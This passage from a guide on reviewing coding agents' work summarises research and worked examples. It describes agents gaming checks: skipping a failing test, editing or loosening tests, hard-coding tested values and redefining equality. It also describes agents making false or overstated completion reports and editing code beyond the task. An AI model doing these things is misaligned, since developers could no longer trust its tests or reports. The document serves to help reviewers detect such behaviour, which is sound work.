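Patel and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when prompted to consider edge cases and details missing from the task. In another condition, the agent reviewed its own finished patch with the tool's built-in review command.

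| Model | Instruction | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 84% | 18% |
| | Consider edge cases | 83% | 32% |
| | Review your patch | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 78% | 25% |
| | Consider edge cases | 75% | 33% |
| | Review your patch | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 60% | 17% |
| | Consider edge cases | 45% | 14% |
| | Review your patch | 57% | 18% |

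The instruction to consider edge cases clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol and probably helped Claude Opus 5, with little harm to their work on the original task. It didn't help Claude Sonnet 5, and it made that model do worse on the original task. Self-review lowered the completion rate of all three models, so anyone who uses it should rerun the task's tests afterwards. The score also doesn't account for unneeded defensive code, which an agent may write more of when it is looking for problems to prevent.

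### Checks that bypass the user's route

An agent can handle an edge case correctly in one function and still leave the user with the old behaviour. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internal routine for merging data that passed the agent's own test, but the live service never called it and kept merging data the old way.

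Feng and colleagues' benchmark has 61 tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements step by step and reports failures. They examined every failed run by 12 models. In 75.3% of these runs, the agent had either omitted a relevant check of the route a user would take, or had tested a helper function or a stand-in instead. They did not apply the same analysis to the successful runs, so the figure does not show how much skipping the check raises the risk of failure.

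Even after the agent was told about a failure, only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections. When the agent did fix the requirement the user had complained about, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Reviewers should therefore repeat every check after a correction, including those that passed before.

Feedback still helped. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when the user stated all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the user gave them one at a time, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures.

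### When the task never stated the case

Code can fail a hidden test because the test checks for something the requester never asked for. The SWE-bench task django-16667 began with a report that a date form in Django, a web framework, crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The developers' fix returns the text "0-0-0" for such a date, and their test checks for exactly that text, which isn't in the report. An agent could stop the crash by returning the date as the user typed it, much as Django does for other invalid dates, and still fail the test.

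*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) cites an audit of 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

The undecided cases in the PatchDiff study raise a milder version of the same difficulty. In one, saving a chart made with the plotting library matplotlib caused a crash. The agent's patch dropped the chart's link to its drawing surface, and the link was still missing after the user reloaded the chart. The developers' patch kept the link available. No stated requirement settles which patch is right, although one may well suit users better.

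Before calling an edge case missed, a reviewer should check whether the task description, the project's documentation or the behaviour of existing code covers it. If none of them does, the reviewer should ask the requester how to handle it, and the answer should be added to the task description. The agent may still deserve some criticism if the gap was obvious and it neither asked nor mentioned its assumption.

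### Working through the cases

1. List the input classes and failure paths before reading the code. An input class is a group of inputs that the program should treat alike, and a failure path is what happens when something goes wrong, such as a missing file. For `parse_amount`, the list might contain plain numbers, correctly placed thousands commas, misplaced commas, decimal commas, negative amounts, empty text and text that is not a number. Write the expected result beside each one.

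Gerek and colleagues tested an automated version of this step. One model explored the repository and wrote a list of criteria before seeing any patch, and another model marked each patch against the list without running it. Given one patch that passed the benchmark's tests and one that failed, the method gave the passing patch the higher score about 83% of the time. Writing a new list changed the scores roughly four times as much as marking the patches again with the same list, which suggests that the choice of cases deserves the most care. A checklist does not replace running the code, because 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one.

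2. Trace each case to a line and a test. If either is missing, mark the case for a closer look. A coverage tool is little help here, because it would report the comma line as tested as soon as one test used "1,234.50". The reviewer also needs to know whether the test would fail if the line were wrong, which mutation testing can help to establish by planting small bugs in the code.

3. Run the old and new versions on the same boundary inputs. Boundary inputs lie at the edge of a class, such as zero, the largest allowed value or a comma one place too far to the right. Check out the starting commit in a separate folder, pass the same list of texts to both versions and record errors as results:

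   ```python
   def outcome(parse, text):
       try:
           return parse(text)
       except Exception as error:
           return type(error).__name__
   ```

A change from an error to a number then appears as a difference. The reviewer should be able to explain every difference by what the task asked for. Old bank files are good inputs too, because they contain oddities that nobody would think to invent.

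4. Use property-based tests where someone can state a rule. Such a test describes something that must hold for every input of a certain kind, and a tool such as Python's Hypothesis library generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Three rules for `parse_amount` would be:

   - Text without a comma gives the same result as before.
   - An amount written with correct thousands commas comes back as the same amount.
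   - Text with a comma in any other place causes an error.

The agent's line satisfies the first two rules for every input, so a reviewer who tested only those would find nothing. It breaks the third on "12,50". Property-based tests depend on someone thinking of the right rule, and the list from the first step is a good place to look for it. The generator should build its inputs from digits, commas and points, because purely random text seldom looks like an amount.

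5. Exercise the real entry point, which here is the importer. Import a small file that contains both "1,234.50" and "12,50", and look at the amounts that the program stores. The importer may alter the text before it calls `parse_amount`, or catch the function's errors and carry on. In either case, a test of the function alone would give the wrong impression.

For the comma fault, the repair is to delete commas only when they are in the right places:

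```python
if re.fullmatch(r"-?[1-9]\d{0,2}(,\d{3})+(\.\d+)?", text):
    text = text.replace(",", "")
```

The pattern matches one to three digits, followed by one or more groups of a comma and three digits, and an optional decimal part. "1,234.50" matches, while "12,50" and "1.234,50" do not, so they raise an error again. "1,234" also matches and becomes 1234, although the old function rejected it and a European bank could have used it to mean 1.234. The maintainer's request does not settle that case, so the reviewer should ask about it before merging.

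## Whether the tests themselves were weakened

The project already had a test that would have caught the comma fault. It requires `parse_amount` to reject "12,50", and the agent's code fails it. The diff of `test_amounts.py` explains why CI stayed green:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="comma handling changed")
 def test_rejects_decimal_comma():
     with pytest.raises(ValueError):
         parse_amount("12,50")
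```

The added line makes pytest, the project's test framework, skip the test below it, which is the one skipped test in the CI result. If the agent had never considered decimal commas, it would have had no reason to touch this test, so it probably saw the test fail and switched it off. Reviewers can check this in the session record.

### Signs in the diff and the log

An agent can turn a failing run green in several ways without correcting the code, and nearly all of them leave a trace.

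| What the agent did | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|
| Deleted a test | A removed test function or file; a test name missing from the log |
| Skipped a test | A new `skip` marker, or `xfail`, which tells pytest to expect a failure; a higher count of skipped tests |
| Loosened an assertion | A check for an exact value replaced by a check that some value exists; a wider tolerance; a broader class of accepted errors |
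| Replaced the component under test | A stand-in, usually called a mock, for the very function that the test is supposed to check |
| Wrote code for the tested values only | A condition in the code that matches an input from the tests; often no change to any test file |
| Made a CI step optional | `continue-on-error: true` in a GitHub workflow; a lower coverage threshold; a narrower rule for when a job runs |

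A loosened assertion for `parse_amount` might check only that the result for "1234.50" is not `None`, so any number would pass. A test of the importer might replace `parse_amount` with a stand-in that returns 1234.50, then check that the importer stored 1234.50. That is a fair test of the importer, but it gives no evidence about `parse_amount`.

A small edit to the CI settings can hide failing tests. If the test command changes from `pytest` to `pytest || true`, the step succeeds even when tests fail.

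Code that handles only the tested values is the hardest of these to spot, because the tests themselves can be unchanged. An agent could add a line that returns 1234.50 whenever the text is "1,234.50", and the test of the new feature would pass. A reviewer can catch this by trying a similar value, such as "2,345.60".

### When a test should change

Agents often have good reason to edit existing tests. If the project had a test requiring an error for "1,234.50", the agent would have had to change it, because the maintainer asked for the opposite. But the maintainer also told the agent to leave all other input alone, so the old expectation in the test for "12,50" still holds. "Comma handling changed" describes what the agent's code does, but the maintainer never changed the requirement for "12,50".

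When an agent has changed what a test expects, the reviewer should look for the words in the task that make the old expectation wrong. If there are none, the edit needs another justification, such as that the test used a function's old name or that its expected value was wrong from the start. If the agent thinks a test is wrong, it should say so and let the maintainer decide.

What replaced the old expectation also matters. A legitimate edit usually replaces one exact expectation with another. For example, a test that expected an error might now expect the number 1234.50. A weakened test checks the behaviour less precisely or not at all. Removed lines alone don't prove that the tests were weakened, since the agent may have moved the same assertion to another test.

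Skipping a test can also be legitimate, for example when it needs a database that the CI machine lacks. The skip condition should then name the missing database, and the test should still run somewhere else.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is hard to measure how often agents exploit tests, because the tests show the same passing result whether or not the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, so every pass is an exploit.

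ImpossibleBench takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and makes the tests contradict the task descriptions. One version changes a single expected value, for example to 5 when the description implies that f(2) is 4. The other keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5. No program that follows the description can pass, so any pass is a violation of the description.

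A language model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the developer patch or the unchanged code could pass. They told the agents to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if the description and the tests conflicted. The agents could still edit the test files and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failures.

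GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks that had an added contradictory test, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. When a single value was changed instead, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

The agents got their passes in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the demanded value.
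- They redefined equality for the returned object, so that any comparison with it came out true.
- They counted the calls to a function and gave different answers to the same input, which can satisfy both 4 and 5.

On the tasks with an added contradictory test, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A reviewer who checks only for changes to test files would therefore catch most violations by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss many by GPT-5 and o3.

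Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the behaviour. On the LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strict one. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's far less. Making the tests read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it can't prevent the other three methods. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but made the agents somewhat less successful on ordinary tasks.

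Automated review by language models detected 86% to 89% of the violations in the agents' attempts on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

These rates come from 2025 models in a situation that developers seldom create on purpose. They also count every test edit as a violation, even when an agent corrects a plainly contradictory test and reports the correction, which disobeys an instruction but misleads no one. The benchmark measures how agents behave when they cannot pass honestly, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary work.

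### When the agent can pass honestly

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, has newer figures, from an internal model working on coding tasks used for training. An automated review found that the model tampered with tests in about 4% of runs and with the system that runs them in about 8%. In 30% of runs, the model fitted its code too closely to tests it could see.

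The model solved 60% of tasks overall, but between 41% and 52% in runs that showed any one of the three behaviours. Tampering may not have caused the failures, since an agent may be more likely to tamper when it is already stuck. The review also flagged behaviour that could lead to an unearned pass, which is a wider category than proven cheating. The rates come from one model in training and should not be applied to the agents that developers use.

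Dhuri checked whether finished coding-agent products tampered with tests while he was testing the effect of a rules file. Four agents worked through small repositories whose tasks called for new tests, and they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. His screen flagged a step if the agent removed assertion lines from an existing test file or added a skip marker, or if its version passed its tests but failed the repository's original ones.

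The screen flagged 45 steps in which agents had removed a total of 101 assertion lines. It found no added skip markers and no case where the original tests failed but the agent's passed, so the removed lines were not hiding a failure that the original tests would have caught. A removed assertion is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove misconduct.

The result has limits. Dhuri built the repositories himself, and each application file was only about 60 to 120 lines long. The screen could not detect when an agent replaced the component under test with a stand-in but removed no assertions. Most importantly, these agents had little to gain from tampering because they could nearly always pass honestly. Without the rules file, their code passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on average.

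That difference probably explains much of the gap between Dhuri's result and ImpossibleBench. Neither study gives a rate for current agents in large projects, but together they suggest that test changes deserve more suspicion when the session record shows a long series of failed runs before the first passing one. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average violation rate from 33% to 38%.

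### Honest tests that check too little

An agent can, in good faith, add tests that would pass whether or not the code worked. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, checked for this in 90 test-writing tasks. Each agent's tests had to pass on the working program and then fail when the code under test was replaced with a version that did nothing.

In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote tests for `handle_mail_rule`, the function that processes incoming email in the document manager paperless-ngx. It chose to test a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen, and asserted that the function returned 0, that the program made no calls to the mail server's update command, and that the mailbox still held two messages. The researchers then replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. The tests still passed, because all three assertions also hold for a function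 that does nothing but return 0.

The reference solution tested cases where the function has to act. For example, one assertion checks that deleting mail shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one, so it fails if the function stops working.

Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern in other failures by the top models. The agents' tests covered a lot of code but made weak assertions about it. They checked what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The skipped test in the `parse_amount` project is the kind the agents rarely wrote, since it checks that the function still rejects something.

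The best agent in the study, GPT-5.4 in Codex, fully succeeded on 44% of the test-writing tasks. Success also required the tests to cover behaviours that experts had listed, so the tests in the other 56% were not all as empty as the mail example. On a smaller set of tasks, scores rose with each release of Claude Opus over eight months. The better models tended to write fewer but more precise tests.

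Replacing a whole function is a crude check, because a test can fail when a function is missing and still pass when a value is wrong. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the study that reverted patches block by block, also inserted 1,962 small bugs into code that agents had changed, across 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recorded which tests caught them.

| Tests | Inserted bugs caught |
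|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The task's own tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests clearly added protection, and they also caught 102 (22.7%) of the bugs that the task's tests missed. But the table doesn't show that agents write better tests than the developers who wrote the existing ones, because those developers wrote theirs before the new code existed and had no chance to cover it. The experiment also included only patches that had passed the task's tests, and the agents' tests might be worse where the patch was wrong.

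The agents' tests missed almost a third of the bugs. They caught 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. If an agent adds behaviour nobody asked for, a reviewer should assume that the tests leave much of it unchecked. Even the task's tests caught only 66.3% of the bugs that altered a constant, such as a limit or a default value, compared with 88.5% of those that altered a condition.

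### How often agents use stand-ins

A mock can make a test fast and repeatable by replacing something slow or unpredictable, such as a database or an outside service. The test is then only as reliable as the mock is accurate, and the mock can become less accurate as the program changes.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Hora and Robbes identified agents' commits by the author and co-author names. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. In repositories with more agent activity, the figures were 36% and 28%, so differences between projects may account for a little of the gap.

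The study counted commits that introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". When Hora and Robbes checked 100 of these commits by hand, 94 did add a stand-in. But the count includes both sensible stand-ins, such as one for a payment service, and those that replace the code under test. A commit with more new tests also has more chances to contain a mock. The comparison group may include work by agents that left no trace in the author names.

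The figures therefore show that agents use mocks more often, but not that they misuse them more often. Agents also added or changed test files more often, in 23% of all their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

The reviewer should check which real component each new mock replaces. If a mock replaces the component that the task changed, another test has to run the real one. Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocks in the agent's instruction file, though they did not test whether that helps.

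### Checking the tests

1. Read the changes to tests and CI before the code, so that the code doesn't make them seem natural. Include files that control tests without containing any, such as `conftest.py` and `pytest.ini` in Python projects. Look for removed assertions, new skip markers and new mocks, and match each changed expectation to the words of the task.

2. Compare the test counts with the base branch. The `parse_amount` project had 214 passing tests and no skipped ones before the agent started. The agent added one test and skipped another, so the pull request again shows 214 passes. Only the skipped count gives the change away. Running `pytest -rs` lists each skipped test with its stated reason. Compare the names of the tests as well, using `pytest --collect-only -q`, because an agent that deletes one test and adds another leaves every total the same.

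3. Run the original tests on the new code. In a separate copy of the pull request, restore the old test file with `git restore --source=BASE test_amounts.py`, where BASE is again the commit the agent started from. Restore any changed test settings too. Each failure is either a regression or a result of something the task asked for, and the reviewer should be able to say which. Here, the failure of `test_rejects_decimal_comma` is a regression.

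SWE Atlas grades refactoring tasks in a similar way. It runs the project's tests before and after the agent's change and looks for any that go from passing to failing. It also rejects any edit to a test file. That rule suits refactoring, which should not change behaviour, but would be too strict for tasks that do.

4. Run the new tests on the old code. Check out BASE in another folder and copy in the agent's test file. A test of new behaviour should fail there, and for the right reason: an error about a missing import proves nothing. The test for "1,234.50" fails correctly, because the old function rejects the text. A new test that passes on the old code may still be useful as a guard on existing behaviour, but it is no evidence that the agent's change works.

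Agents seldom leave a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. Goel and colleagues found such a record in 8.7% of the patches that edited tests. The share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A missing record doesn't mean the test is weak, and the reviewer can usually check the test in a minute or two.

5. Break the code on purpose and see whether a test fails. Besides disabling the new code, try smaller faults, such as a reversed condition or a changed constant. For a large change, a mutation testing tool can insert them automatically; the study of inserted bugs used one for Python called mutmut. Some of the resulting changes won't affect what the program does, so a surviving bug calls for a look at the code before anyone writes another test.

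The fifth check also shows why the skipped test matters. The repaired `parse_amount` deletes commas only if exactly three digits follow each one. If a reviewer changes `\d{3}` in its pattern to `\d+`, the function accepts "12,50" again. The test run could still pass with the skip marker in place, because `test_rejects_decimal_comma`, which would fail, doesn't run.

The agent should therefore remove the marker and leave the test as the developers wrote it. CI would then report 215 tests passed and none skipped on the repaired code.

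## Whether the agent's claims about its work are true

In its work report on the `parse_amount` pull request, the agent wrote that "all 215 tests pass". It also claimed to have imported a sample bank file and found that the totals matched. A reviewer can check the first claim in the CI log, because CI ran the same tests. But CI never imports a bank file, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence of the import.

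A claim in a work report is unsupported if the available records contradict it, which makes it false, or if they do not establish it, in which case it may still be true.

### When the records support "the tests pass"

A reviewer can accept the sentence "I ran the tests and they pass" if the session record or the CI log contains a run that meets four conditions:

- The run included the tests that the agent is talking about.
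- It used the final version of the code, with no edits afterwards.
- It finished, and its output reports success.
- It did not skip or leave out any test that matters for the change.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, applied a similar rule to agents' bug fixes. Gao accepted a claim of completion only if the latest result of each of two named checks was a pass and was for the final source code, which Gao identified by a digital fingerprint. If a test program crashed before it reached a check, Gao recorded the result as unknown, not a failure.

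Agents seldom skip testing. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) examined 600 submissions by five models. Half the submissions had failed hidden tests, and the agents had run a test or a checking script before 99.7% of those and 98.7% of the successful ones. But a test command in the record does not prove that any test ran. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent's edit used a name that the file did not import. The test runner relied on the edited function, so both requested test suites stopped before reaching the tests, but the agent still claimed a fix.

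A partial test run is easy to mistake for a full one, because `pytest test_amounts.py` and `pytest` both end with a count of passed tests. In 184 of the 300 failed submissions that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent claimed success after its last run passed. That run used the repository's own tests in 93 cases, and a narrower selection or a script the agent had written itself in the other 91.

If the agent edits the code after a full test run, even to tidy it up, that run no longer shows that the code passes. The reviewer can check the session record for edits made after the last full run.

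Agents also leave out failures. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, a test that the graders later found failing had appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still shown as failing the last time it appeared. The agents submitted this work as finished, though some may have disclosed the failure in their final message.

An agent can miss a failure because it filtered the output before reading it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code style, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed the number of files checked and that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Shortening a test log carries the same risk, since in a standard shell `pytest | tail -5` counts as successful even when tests fail, because the shell returns the exit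 status of `tail`.

Finally, an agent can cite a test that really passed but claim more than the test showed. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin using a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Even a full test run may not execute the code the agent changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests executed none of the changed lines. The claim "all existing tests pass" can be true of such a pull request and still provide almost no information about the new code.

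A test can also execute the changed code and pass for the wrong reason. Gao gives an example from Django, where calling `flush()` on an output wrapper was supposed to flush the underlying output. One model's patch instead flushed the output on every `write()` and left `flush()` ineffective. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point, so the writes alone made it pass. An agent could truthfully report that this test passes, but it would be wrong to claim that `flush()` works.

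The tests may even be out of date. Cuadron and Gupta asked Claude Fable 5 to add one function to a Python project called lkml. Two existing tests were already failing because they expected a colon that an earlier request had ruled out. The agent put the colon back, which was outside its task, and reported "All 87 tests pass". The claim was true, but the edit broke what the two previous requests had asked for.

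Across the 600 submissions, the agent's last run had passed in 78.0% of the failed cases and 73.0% of the successful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A true claim about passing tests is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, much as Wang and colleagues found in FEATUREARC. After confirming such a claim, the reviewer still needs to check the scope, edge cases and tests.

### How common unfaithful claims are

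Yang and colleagues used one sample to measure how often reports contain unfaithful claims, meaning claims that contradict or go beyond the records, and a separate sample to identify the kinds of unfaithful claims.

To measure frequency, researchers picked 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat dataset and took one work report from each where possible, keeping 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool output before it, and another verified the labels.

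They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

This count is strict, because one wrong detail is enough to mark a long report as unfaithful. The agents do better when claims are counted individually. The researchers later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and their published accuracy figures imply that about 484 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

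The true share of affected reports could also be higher than 37%. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because a test was missing from the record, and they left claims unresolved when evidence was unavailable. They say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all coding agents. SWE-chat also excludes private company projects.

### What agents get wrong in their reports

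Yang and colleagues used a different sample to classify the kinds of false claim. They started from the false self-reports that Tang and colleagues had collected, which had grown over time as a share of recorded failures. They kept cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which gave them 339 claims.

| Category | Share of the 339 challenged claims | Example |
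|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it as the cause |
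| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the edit to a different part of the interface |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

They do not describe the 435 randomly sampled reports. All 339 claims are errors that a developer noticed, and a feature that still doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong count or a mistaken explanation. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenged.

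Only 21 of the 339 claims gave the wrong outcome for a check, and 13 misdescribed the agent's past actions. In 110 claims, the agent presented work as complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it said the code would behave a certain way under a condition that the code did not handle. In another 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful build, as proof that the feature worked.

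In one case of unfinished work, a developer wanted the agent to bring an existing pull request up to date. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository).

The developer noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried pushing to the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then found that it had been using the wrong repository, pushed the same commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to that commit. The 225 passes were genuine, but the tests did not check whether the code had reached the pull request. A reviewer can catch this error by comparing the latest commit on the pull request with the one the agent tested.

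In the other case, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not started, so the health check had tested the old version. A reviewer who reads such a result needs to compare the version it lists with the version that contains the fix.

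Sorting out a false claim usually takes a few exchanges. In 286 cases that the researchers traced, the median was three messages from the developer and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time, though the agent time exceeded 32 minutes in a tenth of the cases. These figures include finishing or repairing the work as well as correcting the report, but not the time the developer spent reading and thinking.

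### What a detector catches and misses

Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to look for unfaithful claims automatically. It prompts a language model, GPT-6 Astra, with the work report, the session record up to that point and instructions based on the four categories. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the record and returns a judgement with supporting evidence.

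For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98%, about 421 of 484 | 59.71%, about 289 of 484 |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93%, about 421 of 463 | 78.75%, about 289 of 367 |
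| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | about 42 of 1,872 | about 78 of 1,872 |

The detailed instructions helped. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the saved code loaded each new page when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the simple question missed.

FaithDetector still missed about 13 in 100 unfaithful claims. About 1 in 30 of the claims it did not flag was unfaithful, so a reviewer should not accept an important claim just because FaithDetector did not flag it. It also flagged some reasonable inferences. One agent reported that the command `npm install` had created a lockfile, which the command normally does. FaithDetector flagged this claim because the agent had not checked the folder afterwards.

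The tool needs the session record, so it cannot help a reviewer who has only the pull request. It also cannot recover evidence missing from the record. The researchers warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the tool's output, which would inflate its scores. They have not tested it on company projects or measured whether its alarms lead reviewers to better decisions.

### Descriptions that do not match the diff

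Without a session record, a reviewer can at least compare the pull request description with the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* did this automatically for 23,247 pull requests from five agents. It scored each description on three signals between 0 and 1 and combined them:

s = 0.3 × s₁ + 0.4 × s₂ + 0.3 × s₃

Here s₁ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, s₂ whether the pull request changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, and s₃ whether the wording suits the type of task. The researchers flagged any description that scored below 0.61. If a description mentions new tests but the diff contains no test file, s₂ could fall to 0. The total would then be at most 0.6, so the description would be flagged.

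The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The two methods measure different things, so this figure and the 37.24% in the other study can both be right. The score roughly compares a description with a list of changed files, so it cannot detect a false claim about a deployment or a test run, such as "all 215 tests pass". The method also missed many of the mismatches it was designed to find. In a set of 600 pull requests that people labelled, it caught 54.8% of the clearly misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

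The researchers then sorted 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4%, the agent claimed to have made changes that were not in the diff. Another 18.8% were generic or unfinished. Most of the rest left out significant changes.

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap is partly due to Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and whose pull requests were merged less often in general. If projects had merged each agent's flagged pull requests at the same rate as its others, they would have merged about 69% of the flagged ones. The mix of agents therefore explains about 11 of the 52 percentage points. The researchers also found a significant association between flagging and merging after accounting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

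Reviewers may have rejected the work for reasons other than a false description. The researchers advise reviewers to check first for an empty diff and for template text such as "[WIP]", which suggests that some flagged pull requests contained little or no finished work. Projects accepted 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests, compared with 62.5% of Codex's and 67.7% of Cursor's. Merged pull requests that had been flagged took longer on average, 55.8 hours compared with 16.0, but this is based on only 115 cases.

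### Claims of completion on a larger task

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked final reports from much bigger jobs. In their benchmark, a coding agent must build or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent can test its work on a few sample cases, and the researchers then grade that work on cases the coding agent has not seen.

The researchers compared each final report with the session record, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received. They counted a report as false only if this evidence contradicted it, so poor results on the unseen cases did not count against it. AI tools helped label the records, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

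| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| Completion reports that the records contradict | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admissions that the records contradict | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports in which agents claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which they admitted a shortfall. A reviewer therefore has more reason to check a claim of success than an admission of failure. The sample is small, however, and the true error rate for reports admitting a shortfall could be as high as about 13%. In almost half of the reports on new agents, the agents admitted that something was unfinished or had failed, which is to their credit.

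In four of the six false reports on new agents, the coding agent vouched for its work even though some or all of the delivered code had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tried. In another report, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations working. One round earlier, Qwen3.6 had received feedback showing that both sample cases scored 5 out of 100 and that no citations matched.

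A report can also mislead readers when the agent has made nothing up, because it may describe a version of the code that wasn't delivered. In the fourth round of one task, GPT-5.5 made several improvements to a control program and described them in its final report. The benchmark, not the agent, selected the version to deliver. It selected the third, which had scored best on the sample cases but contained none of those improvements.

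Software that an agent builds can also report false outcomes. In a third group of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing AI agents. In 13 of 33 deliveries, the modified product reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but the recorded state of the system showed that it had never applied the change. If a code change affects a program's status messages, the reviewer should compare those messages with what the program did.

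### Why a report may be false

A reviewer can't tell from a false claim alone why the agent made it. The agent that counted 14 to-do files had created the four new ones but got the total wrong. An agent that checks only whether `pytest` succeeded might honestly conclude that every test passed, since skipped tests do not make the command fail. Even an agent that saw a test fail may have mistaken the failure for an old problem or lost track of it in a long session.

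Even when a model only has to interpret evidence, without writing any code, it can report the right result but be wrong about what supports it or how far it applies. Gao gave two language models records of earlier checks and asked them to report the results. All 122 pass-or-fail labels they gave were correct, but 16 of the 128 responses misstated facts in the records, and 11 others drew conclusions beyond what the records covered.

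Training may also encourage agents to overstate what they have done. Developers often train AI models by giving better answers a higher reward. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and answers that sound complete, because accurate self-reporting is harder to measure. If a language model assigns the reward and gives higher scores to confident closing messages, training would reinforce those messages whether or not they are true.

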